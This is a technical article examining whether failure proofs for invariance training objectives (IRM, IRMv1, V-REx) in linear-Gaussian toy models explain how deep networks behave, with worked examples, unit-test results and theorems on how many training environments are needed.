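# Whether linear-Gaussian failure analyses of invariance objectives transfer to deep networks

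## Invariance objectives, toy models and the question of transfer

An invariance objective is a training criterion for a machine-learning model that must work on data unlike its training data. The model trains on data from several sources, and the objective penalizes reliance on patterns that change between sources. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the best-known version, IRM, which they intended for neural networks. Within two years, other researchers had proved that IRM and its relatives can fail. The best-known proofs concern very small models with Gaussian features, exact optimization and unlimited data. A deep network learns its own features by gradient descent from a limited sample, so the proofs do not by themselves explain why a network fails.

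### Cows, camels and environments

The standard illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels in pictures. Most photographed cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then gets a cow on a beach wrong. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found the same problem with real images in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where recognition systems handled cows on Alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified cows on beaches. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, suggests in *Against All Likelihood* that such a network learns the background rule for most pictures and memorizes the few that contradict it. Its training error can then be zero although it has not learned what a cow looks like.

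Suppose now that the pictures come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Each country is an environment, meaning one of several data sources or conditions, each with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Keeping the two collections separate preserves the information that the link between cows and grass varies. This makes it possible to distinguish invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment (the animal's shape), from environmental features, whose relation to the label changes (the background). Many papers call environmental features "spurious". Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word because a feature caused by the label has a real connection with it, even if the strength of that connection varies.

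The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average training loss over the pooled data:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ pooled examples, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The goal of ERM is low average risk over the training environments, while invariant learning is meant to achieve low risk in the worst environment that could occur, even if it is absent from the training data.

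To say which environments "could turn up", theorists use a structural equation model (SEM), which generates each variable from its causes plus noise. Environments change some of its equations and leave others fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues give this one:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ denotes Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ can change freely between environments. The noise in $Y$ can also change within a finite range, but the expected value of $Y$ given its causes must stay the same. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

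A least-squares regression on $X_1$ alone gives it the weight 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which depend on the environment. So $X_1$ is the invariant feature and $X_2$ the environmental one. With equal data from both environments, the average $\sigma^2$ is 15, so ERM gives $X_1$ the weight 1/16 and $X_2$ the weight 15/16. The table compares the ERM rule with the invariant one. Its last two columns give the quantities that the objectives in the next subsection penalize.

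| Rule | Risk at $\sigma^2=10$ | Risk at $\sigma^2=20$ | Risk at $\sigma^2=0.1$ (unseen) | Summed IRMv1 penalty, before weighting | Variance of the two training risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 25 |
| ERM: $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1+\tfrac{15}{16}X_2$ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.0004 |

The ERM rule is more than ten times better in training but almost nine times worse in a low-noise environment with $\sigma^2=0.1$. Environments that set $X_2$ to extreme values, such as a million, can make its error arbitrarily large.

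### IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx

IRM splits the predictor into a featurizer $\Phi$, which maps an input to features, and a final classifier $w$, which acts on them. It then looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e\big(w\circ\Phi\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad R^e\big(w\circ\Phi\big)\le R^e\big(v\circ\Phi\big)\ \text{ for every } v \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

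Here $\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $w\circ\Phi$ is the complete predictor (first $\Phi$, then $w$), and $v$ is any classifier that could replace $w$. The constraint rules out features on which some environment has a better classifier than the shared one. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the optimal classifier computes the expected label given the features. If $w$ may be any function, the constraint therefore amounts to requiring this expectation to be the same in all training environments wherever their features overlap.

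The constraint contains a separate minimization for each environment, which makes the problem very hard to solve for a network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical form, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the prediction, and the final classifier is a single number $w$, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies it. The gradient $\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if one scaled all predictions slightly. If the gradient is zero, no small rescaling would lower that risk. The coefficient $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary risk.

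For the ERM rule in this example, the gradient is about +0.59 in the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and −0.59 in the other. The two cancel in the pooled data, so ERM settles on this rule. IRMv1 squares each gradient separately, so they cannot cancel. Among all rules $aX_1+bX_2$, only the invariant rule and the rule that always predicts zero have a zero gradient in both environments, and the risk term rules out the second. The invariant rule has a summed training risk of 30, against 1.9 for the ERM rule, so it has the lower total objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

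Risk extrapolation, or V-REx, penalizes something simpler. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, who proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), reasoned that a predictor which relies only on stable relationships should do about equally well everywhere:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training environments, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of their risks, and $\beta\ge 0$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta=0$ the objective reduces to ERM, and as $\beta$ grows the penalty for unequal risks dominates. V-REx fails on the example above (last column of the table) because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments, which gives the invariant rule very unequal risks and the ERM rule nearly equal ones. Krueger and colleagues report the same weakness on linear-Gaussian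 SEM tasks in which the noise level varies. In other settings, where the distribution of the inputs shifts as well, they found V-REx more reliable than IRM.

### Why theorists use small Gaussian models

The example needed only a few lines of algebra, and this is the attraction of such models. The one that Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed has become a common reference point. A label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise, and the rest follows from it:

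$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e)$$

The vector $z_c$ holds the invariant features, with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in each coordinate. The vector $z_e$ holds the environmental features, whose parameters $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ differ between environments. The learner observes only $x$, which the map $f$ produces by mixing the two kinds of feature. When $f$ is linear and the learner fits linear predictors, this is a linear-Gaussian model.

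A linear map of Gaussian features is Gaussian. If the learned features have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the log-odds of $y=1$ given a feature vector $z$ are exactly $2\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, so the best classifier has weights $2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The optimal invariant predictor, meaning the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and no environmental ones, has weights $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ on $z_c$ and zero on $z_e$.

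The IRM constraint therefore requires $2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ to be the same in every training environment, so one can look for unwanted solutions by hand. For example, a single environmental feature might have mean $y$ and variance 1 in one environment, and mean $2y$ and variance 2 in another. The best weight is 2 in both, so the feature satisfies the constraint although its distribution changes. In a third environment, where the feature has mean $-y$ and variance 1, the best weight is −2, and a predictor that uses the weight of 2 learned in training is wrong most of the time. A single feature would satisfy the constraint only by coincidence, but a learner with many environmental features can usually find a combination that does, which is why the best-known theorem has a threshold on the number of environments.

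A failure of this kind can only come from the objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinite samples from each environment to separate the objective's behaviour from the effects of limited data, and they examine the best solution, so the optimizer plays no role either. Wang, He and Cui (2026) similarly explain in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that they work in few dimensions to isolate the objective from feature discovery, optimization and model selection.

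In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) explicitly extrapolate from such a model to larger systems. They believe that learning rules which fail in simple linear classification are unlikely to succeed in more complicated, real-world settings. Failure in the simple case does rule out a general guarantee, since one counterexample is enough. It is weaker evidence of how a rule will perform in a richer model, which changes which solutions exist and which of them training reaches, and that could help or hurt. Arjovsky and colleagues found an early hint of this. Their positive theorem for linear models requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation, yet two environments were often enough in their experiments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient number, but counts from linear theory were evidently a poor guide to those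 experiments.

The table lists what the linear-Gaussian analyses idealize.

| Idealization | What the toy model assumes | How a trained network differs |
|---|---|---|
| Features given | The model contains the invariant and environmental features from the start, and the learner only weights them | The network has to form features from pixels or words, and may form some and miss others |
| Linear mixing | The input is a linear function of the features | An image is a strongly nonlinear function of what it shows |
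| Gaussian noise | Means and covariances determine the best classifier | Features can be discrete, skewed or clustered, so means and covariances do not settle the matter |
| Unlimited samples | The learner knows every environment's risk exactly | The learner estimates risks and penalties from the examples it trains on, and may fit all of them |
| Global optimum | The learner finds the best solution of the objective | Gradient descent stops at one solution among many, which depends on the starting point and the training schedule |
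| Exact constraint | The classifier is exactly optimal in every training environment | A penalty of finite weight trades invariance against training loss |
| Worst-case test | The test environment may be the most harmful one possible | A benchmark uses a few particular test environments, often milder ones |

Almost no analysis makes all seven assumptions. The positive theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not require Gaussian data. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a result for nonlinear mixing, and Wald and colleagues study finite samples with more dimensions than examples. Wang and colleagues replace each coefficient of a linear predictor with a product of two trainable weights, which adds rudimentary feature learning.

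Treating IRMv1 as an exact constraint obscures two gaps between the penalized objective and full invariance. First, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the penalized and constrained problems coincide only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is infinite. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes that the literature uses the name IRMv1 for both versions, which blurs this distinction. Second, even the strict constraint only requires a zero gradient with respect to a single multiplier, which is weaker than full invariance. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats IRMv1 as a heuristic that captures the aim of a common classifier in simple linear settings but is "one bias among many" in large networks.

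### Three senses of transfer

Transfer here means agreement between a toy model's prediction and a trained network's behaviour, which can hold for the outcome, the dependence or the mechanism. The outcome matches if the method does no better than ERM in the network, as the theorem suggests. The dependence matches if failure also varies with the quantity named in the theorem, for instance if it disappears once there are enough environments. The mechanism matches if the network reaches the bad solution for the reason given in the proof, such as a combination of environmental features that happens to look invariant.

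An experiment can produce the failure a theorem predicts without the theorem's mechanism being the cause. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) turned the cows and camels example into a small numerical problem with five invariant features, which represent the animal, and five environmental features, which represent the background. The animal determines the label perfectly, but its features are a hundred times smaller in scale than those of the background, which agrees with the animal in 95% to 99% of the examples. At test time they shuffled the background features, so that only the animal features were useful. With three training environments, IRMv1 misclassified 42% to 50% of the test examples and ERM 40% to 47%. In a second problem, the invariant features separate the classes by a small margin and the environmental features by a large but changing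 one. Error rates were similar, at 48% to 49% for IRMv1 and 47% to 48% for ERM. Both results would seem to support a theorem that predicts failure when there are fewer environments than environmental features.

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. On the small-margin problem, IRMv1 came close to the best possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of environmental features, so the dependence on the number of environments also matched the theorem. On the cows and camels problem, ERM still did better than IRMv1. Aubin and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rule that uses only the faint animal features needs very large weights, which gradient descent has trouble reaching. Also, as the number of features grows, the background alone becomes more likely to fit the training set perfectly, and a penalty computed from training error may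 then fail to rule it out. So on this problem the outcome agreed with the theorem, but the dependence on the number of environments did not, and neither did the proposed mechanism, which doesn't involve that number. Both problems are also linear and have only ten inputs, and a deep network can fail in many more ways.

Other work has found more ways that IRM can miss the invariant predictor. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with two binary features where two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors, but a relaxed form of IRM still fails because its constraint admits predictors that are not invariant. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that when each environment has too little data, IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor even if there are more environments than environmental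 features. It also reports that the penalty is close to zero when this happens.

A comparison with ERM alone is therefore weak evidence for any particular theorem. Lopez-Paz concedes that the empirical evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited", citing two largely theoretical papers and a benchmark study, but a poor benchmark score could have any of the causes above. The cause matters in practice because the remedies differ. More environments would fix the small-margin problem but not the one Kamath and colleagues constructed, which requires changing the constraint itself.

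## Proofs about the best solution in Gaussian models

The small-margin unit test, which IRMv1 nearly solved once it had about six environments, closely resembles the model in which Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the best-known failure results for IRM. Their theorem for linear models gives an exact threshold on the number of environments. In a second theorem, for nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and acts like ERM elsewhere. Both theorems concern the solutions that the objective allows or scores better than others. They don't address whether training reaches those solutions, which matters much more for the nonlinear theorem than for the linear one.

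### The linear theorem

This section uses the model from the previous section, with $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$, whose parameters $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The map $f$ from features to observation must be injective (different features never produce the same observation), so a suitable featurizer can recover the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental than invariant dimensions, and fewer environments than either.

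Let $E$ be the number of training environments, and let $f$ and the featurizer be linear. The theorem has two halves:

- If $E>d_e$ and the environments are not degenerate (a condition explained with the example below), every featurizer that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores $z_e$. The optimal invariant predictor has the lowest risk among them, so it solves IRM.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, there is a featurizer that uses $z_e$, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

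The proof of the second half constructs the unwanted featurizer. It looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 in the space of environmental features such that

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant shared by all environments. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and they have a solution because the means are linearly independent. The resulting feature is again Gaussian:

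$$p^{\top}z_e\mid y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(y\,\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu,\;\sigma_e^2\big)$$

As in the single-feature example of the previous section, its mean and variance may both change while their ratio stays the same, so the best weight is $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. Given the label, the new feature is also independent of $z_c$, so the two contributions to the log-odds simply add up:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z_c,\,p^{\top}z_e)}{P(y=-1\mid z_c,\,p^{\top}z_e)}=\frac{2\mu_c^{\top}z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+2\tilde\mu\,p^{\top}z_e+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

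None of the coefficients depends on the environment, so the constraint holds. The predictor also has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor because it optimally uses the same features plus an informative extra one.

The argument uses the Gaussian assumption twice. The assumption keeps $p^{\top}z_e$ in the same family of distributions as $z_e$, and it reduces the best classifier to a ratio of mean to variance, so each environment contributes one equation.

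The success half depends on linearity much more than the failure half does. The failure only requires that the learner can compute $p^{\top}z_e$ from $x$. A flexible network that can undo a nonlinear $f$ can also do this, so the bad solution remains available to it. The success proof relies on counting the directions that a linear featurizer could use and showing that enough environments rule them all out, and no such count exists for arbitrary functions.

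A bad solution need not use any invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when $E\le d_e$ and classes are roughly balanced, a purely environmental predictor satisfies the constraint and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. In their simulations with $\sigma_e=1$, the left side of this inequality was close to $\sqrt{d_e-E}$ and the right side was typically about $\sqrt{d_c}$. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant dimensions, the environmental predictor would therefore make fewer errors until there were about 90 environments. The simulations also suggest that the bad solution's advantage shrinks gradually as environments are added, although the exact constraint excludes that solution only at $E=d_e+1$.

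### A worked example

Take one invariant feature with mean $y$ and two environmental features, all with variance 1, and equally frequent classes. The two training environments have environmental means $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The direction $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$p^{\top}\mu_1=\frac{3+1}{\sqrt2}=2\sqrt2,\qquad p^{\top}\mu_2=\frac{1+3}{\sqrt2}=2\sqrt2,$$

so the combined feature has mean $2\sqrt2\,y$ and variance 1 in both environments.

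The invariant predictor uses the sign of $z_c$. For $y=1$, $z_c$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, so the probability of error is $F(-1)\approx15.9\%$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. The combined predictor uses the sign of $z_c+2\sqrt2\,p^{\top}z_e$. For $y=1$, this score has mean $1+8=9$ and variance $1+8=9$, so the probability of error is $F(-9/3)\approx0.13\%$.

Reversing the first environment makes the environmental mean $(-3,-1)$. The score then has mean $1-8=-7$ and still has a standard deviation of 3, so the error is $F(7/3)\approx99.0\%$. The invariant predictor still errs 15.9% of the time.

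| Predictor | Error with mean $(3,1)$ or $(1,3)$ | Error with mean $(1,1)$ | Error with mean $(-3,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: $z_c$ | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Combined: $z_c+2\sqrt2\,p^{\top}z_e$ | 0.13% | 4.8% | 99.0% |
| Environmental only: $p^{\top}z_e$ | 0.23% | 7.9% | 99.8% |

In this example the combined predictor is also the ERM solution. Swapping the two environmental features turns one training environment into the other, so the best linear predictor for the pooled data must weight the two features equally, and the combined predictor is the best predictor with equal weights. It also satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM and ERM have the same solution. V-REx has this solution too, because the predictor has the same risk in both environments, which makes the V-REx penalty zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for V-REx whenever the environmental variance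 is constant and $E\le d_e$.

A third training environment with mean $(1,1)$ changes this. There $p^{\top}\mu_3=\sqrt2$, so the best weight on the combined feature is half what it is in the other two environments, and no shared classifier is optimal. No other combination can take its place. Write any linear featurizer as $Az_c+Bz_e$. When all the variances are equal, the IRM constraint requires $B\mu_e$ to be the same in every environment, which means

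$$B(\mu_1-\mu_2)=B\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}=0,\qquad B(\mu_1-\mu_3)=B\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=0.$$

The two difference vectors span the plane, so $B=0$ and only invariant features are left. With two environments, only the first equation applies, and $p$ satisfies it.

The mean of the new environment matters, as well as the number of environments. A third mean of $(2,2)$ would not have helped, because it lies on the line through $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, so $p^{\top}\mu_3$ would again be $2\sqrt2$. This is the main kind of degeneracy that the theorem excludes, by requiring that if one environmental mean is a weighted sum of the others, the weights do not add up to 1. When the variances differ, Rosenfeld and colleagues add a condition on them, which random environments satisfy with probability 1.

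Above the threshold, the constraint allows more than one solution because a featurizer may also drop some invariant features. The risk term then selects the predictor that keeps them all. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for directly observed variables. Given suitably varied environments, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all of the label's direct causes and none of the label's direct or indirect effects, so there can be many invariant sets.

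### Does the threshold belong to the problem or to IRM?

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a number of environments that is enough for linear regression. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the learned features have rank $r$, their assumption calls for more than

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

environments in "linear general position", a condition that excludes environments that are too alike. In a regression problem the size of the example above, with $d=3$ and $r=1$, this means more than five environments, where the Gaussian classification theorem needs three.

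The gap becomes much larger when a few features generate a large input. For a 784-pixel image and learned features of rank 10, the formula requires at least 853 environments, even if only 20 environmental features underlie the image, in which case Rosenfeld and colleagues' count is 21. They also object that the earlier theorem doesn't connect the rank of the learned features to the objective and gives no lower bound. However, the earlier theorem covers non-Gaussian data and allows any correlation between the environmental variables and the label noise.

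Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) showed in *Iterative Feature Matching* that a different method can succeed with fewer environments, a question that neither result settles. They let the covariance matrix of the environmental features be almost arbitrary in each environment, but add a random component so that the covariances do not match by accident. Under this assumption, ERM and IRM can still fail whenever $E\le d_e$. For IRM, each environment defines an ellipsoid of features for which the same classifier is optimal. All the ellipsoids pass through the origin, which corresponds to using no features, and a topological argument shows that they generally also meet at a second point, which is a purely environmental solution.

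Their alternative works as follows:

1. Divide the training environments into separate groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest projection of the input whose second moments, given the label, are the same in every environment of the group.
3. Apply the same step to the projected features with the next group, and continue until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

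Invariant features always match, so taking the largest projection preserves them. Some environmental combinations also match within one group by coincidence, but they are unlikely to match again in a new group. Each round at least halves the number of surviving environmental dimensions, so about ten rounds would eliminate 1,000 of them. With high probability, the method recovers the optimal invariant predictor from a number of environments that grows with $\log d_e$, up to smaller factors. Chen and colleagues also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but consider it too brittle and too dependent on the model for wider use.

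A short calculation in the original model shows where the advantage comes from. Write the linear map as $x=S_cz_c+S_ez_e$. Given the label, the covariance of $x$ in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2S_cS_c^{\top}+\sigma_e^2S_eS_e^{\top}$. Subtracting the covariances of two environments gives

$$(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,S_eS_e^{\top}.$$

If the two variances differ, this matrix sends a direction to zero exactly when that direction contains no environmental features. Two environments are then enough, however large $d_e$ is. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) builds a method on such differences. IRM does not use this information because its constraint compares only the best classifiers.

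If the variances are equal, as in the worked example, the subtraction gives zero. The feature $p^{\top}z_e$ then has the same distribution given the label in both training environments, just as $z_c$ does. A different model in which $p^{\top}z_e$ is the invariant feature would generate identical training data, so no method could use those data to determine which feature will remain stable. The threshold therefore applies to any method when the environments differ only in their means, but is a limitation of IRM when their covariances differ too.

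The advantage of feature matching also depends on the distribution of the invariant features given the label staying the same, which is a stronger assumption than IRM's constant relation from features to label. In the regression example of the previous section, the distribution of the cause $X_1$ changes, so a method that matches distributions would discard the right variable.

Chen and colleagues also tried the idea on networks with one to six layers. They added a row of noise pixels to images of handwritten digits, with a covariance that depended on the label and changed between 12 environments. They could not use their iterative method unchanged, because its matching stage does not use the label and would not have extracted useful features. Instead they trained with CORAL, an existing method that matches feature means and covariances while learning to predict the labels. CORAL did better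 than ERM and IRM, and matching at several layers of decreasing width helped further. They designed the noise to fit the theory, so the experiment is only weak evidence about natural images, but it suggests that the difference between objectives can carry over to networks.

### Numerical checks of the threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their theorem on data drawn from the model, with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental ones 99.8%. In five runs with different environments, IRM trained on up to six environments behaved much like ERM and failed badly when they reversed the environmental means. With more than six environments, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor.

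This agreement is imperfect, because training did not always reach the best solution even in a linear model built to match the theorem. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless Rosenfeld and colleagues carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate. With exactly six environments, some runs found the invariant predictor even though the bad solution has a lower objective according to the theorem. They conjecture that at $E=d_e$ the bad solution is a single point, which an optimizer can easily miss.

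The small-margin unit test of Aubin and colleagues is an independent check on the theorem. Its five environmental features have a common variance and random means that differ between environments, so the threshold of six environments applies to any method. IRMv1 needed about six, which matches the threshold. When Aubin and colleagues fixed the number of environments at three and added environmental features, all the methods got worse, as the theorem would suggest.

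*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) reran this test and found a less sharp transition. IRM's average error fell from 48% with three environments to 14% with six, while the best achievable error was about 1%. IRM's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. ERM's error also fell, from 48% to 33%, probably because the random environmental means partly cancel when a learner pools more of them. The useful comparison is therefore how much faster IRM improves than ERM, since error can fall even if the constraint has not begun to work.

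Results on the regression test, a larger version of the cause-and-effect example from the previous section, do not match any of the counts. IRMv1 came close to the best possible error with only three environments for ten inputs, and adding environmental features did not worsen its performance. The threshold therefore does not apply to every linear-Gaussian problem.

A method can also fail a unit test for other reasons. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) found in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* that small changes to the optimal regressor can destabilize IRMv1 and make it generalize worse than ERM, and that the scaling of the problem matters. A high error rate at one setting may reflect this sensitivity, so the dependence on $E$ and $d_e$ is stronger evidence for the theorem.

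The cows and camels test needs another explanation, and Ahuja and colleagues offer one based on how labels arise. In the Gaussian model the classes overlap, so the environmental features add information that the invariant ones lack. In the cows and camels test the animal alone determines the label. A simplified version has an invariant feature $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ that is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and an environmental feature $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ that is also 0 or 1 and usually agrees with it. Consider the rule that predicts 1 if

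$$x_{\mathrm{inv}}+0.5\,x_{\mathrm{spu}}>0.75.$$

The rule makes no errors on any of the four possible inputs, so it satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error in every training environment, and adding environments of the same kind cannot rule it out. But if a test environment sets $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ to 5, the rule predicts 1 even when the label is 0.

Under these conditions, success depends on whether the training data cover the range of feature values seen at test time. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if the training data cover the joint range of all the features, and that both fail if new environmental values can appear. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if cleanly separated invariant features may take new values. Penalizing the information in the predictor's output helps in the intermediate case, where only the environmental features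 go outside their training range. In the cows and camels test with three environments, adding such a penalty reduced ERM's error from 42% to zero.

Ahuja and colleagues believe that most datasets labelled by people belong to this category, because people look at the object, not the background. If so, a theorem about overlapping Gaussian classes is a poor guide to how many environments an image benchmark needs.

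| Result | Data | Method | Number of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Linear regression, not necessarily Gaussian | IRM with features of rank $r$ | More than $d-r+d/r$ are enough |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Gaussian classes, same variance in every environmental coordinate | IRM | $d_e+1$ are necessary and enough |
| Chen and colleagues | Gaussian classes, randomly perturbed covariances | ERM and IRM | $d_e$ are not enough in general |
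| Chen and colleagues | The same | Iterative feature matching | About $\log d_e$ are enough |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Invariant features determine the label, environmental features can take new values | ERM and IRM | No number is enough |

### The nonlinear theorem

For nonlinear featurizers, Rosenfeld and colleagues no longer count environments. They analyse the penalized objective and build a featurizer that treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Around each training mean $\mu_e$, and around its mirror image $-\mu_e$ for the other class, they draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all the training data. Then they define

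$$\Phi_\varepsilon(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ lies in one of the balls}\\ (z_c,\,z_e) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The final classifier is the one that ERM would use. Inside the balls, it receives no environmental features, so the predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor. Outside the balls, the predictor equals the ERM solution.

The construction uses the fact that almost all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from the mean. The parameter $\varepsilon>1$ controls the size of the balls. The table evaluates the bounds for $d_e=200$ environmental features of variance 1, $\varepsilon=2$, ten training environments and means with a squared length of 200. The last two rows are for a new environment, whose distance from the training means depends on a second parameter, $\delta$, set to 3 here.

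| Quantity | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of a training point from its mean | $\sqrt{d_e}$ | 14.1 |
| Radius of each ball | $\sqrt{\varepsilon d_e}$ | 20 |
| Largest share of training data outside the balls | $\exp\{-d_e\min(\varepsilon-1,(\varepsilon-1)^2)/8\}$ | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ |
| Bound on the gradient penalty, before weighting | proportional to the square of that share | about $10^{-18}$ |
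| Required distance of the new mean from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ | $(\sqrt\varepsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ | 62.4 |
| Largest share of new data inside the balls | $\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$ | 0.05% |

This predictor is therefore practically indistinguishable from the optimal invariant predictor on the training distribution, where only about one example in 70 billion is expected to fall outside the balls. In a sufficiently distant environment, it agrees with ERM on at least 99.95% of inputs.

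The required distance of 62 is also very conservative. If the means are random with unit variance in each coordinate, two of them are typically about 20 apart. The squared distance from a new point to an old mean is then about $20^2+200=600$, well above the squared radius of 400, so most of the data from an ordinary new environment would already lie outside the balls.

The last part of the theorem concerns environments that reverse the link between environmental features and label. If such an environment is far enough from the balls, and ERM's classifier works reasonably well in each training environment, the constructed predictor's error is at least 97.5% minus the small share of data inside the balls. An exact reversal of a training environment is not far enough away, because its mean, $-\mu_e$, is the centre of one of the balls. The predictor therefore ignores the environmental features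 there and performs well. In the linear example, this kind of reversal caused an error of 99%, so the two theorems predict failure in different test environments.

The numbers depend strongly on the dimension. With 20 environmental features and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound on the share outside the balls rises to 8%, and the predictor is no longer hidden from the objective. Larger balls would hide it again, but they would also contain more of the new environments.

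### Solutions that exist and solutions that training reaches

The nonlinear theorem proves that a bad solution with a nearly optimal objective exists, but not that training finds it. In the linear case below the threshold, the bad solution has a lower objective than the invariant one (0.13% against 15.9% error in the example), so minimizing the objective favors it. In the nonlinear case, the two predictors differ on about one training input in 70 billion. A real dataset would contain no such input, so the objective computed from it would be identical for both.

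Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the bad predictor will often be the preferred solution, because ERM has the lower risk outside the balls. Their argument concerns an exact optimum with unlimited data. The advantage is far too small to influence gradient descent, so what a network does outside the balls depends on its architecture, its starting point and the path of training. To reproduce the construction, a network would have to switch off its environmental features only when an input resembles a known environment. The proof gives no reason to think that training would favour such a switch, but it does show that a small penalty does not guarantee invariance outside the balls.

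*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that, under several conditions, every exact solution of IRM minimizes the worst-case risk over all possible environments. The proof allows any continuous featurizer and classifier and does not assume Gaussian data or a particular SEM. However, training must cover all values of the invariant features, and the learned representation must have more dimensions than those features. For classification, the invariant features must also never completely determine the label, which excludes the cases that Ahuja and colleagues consider typical.

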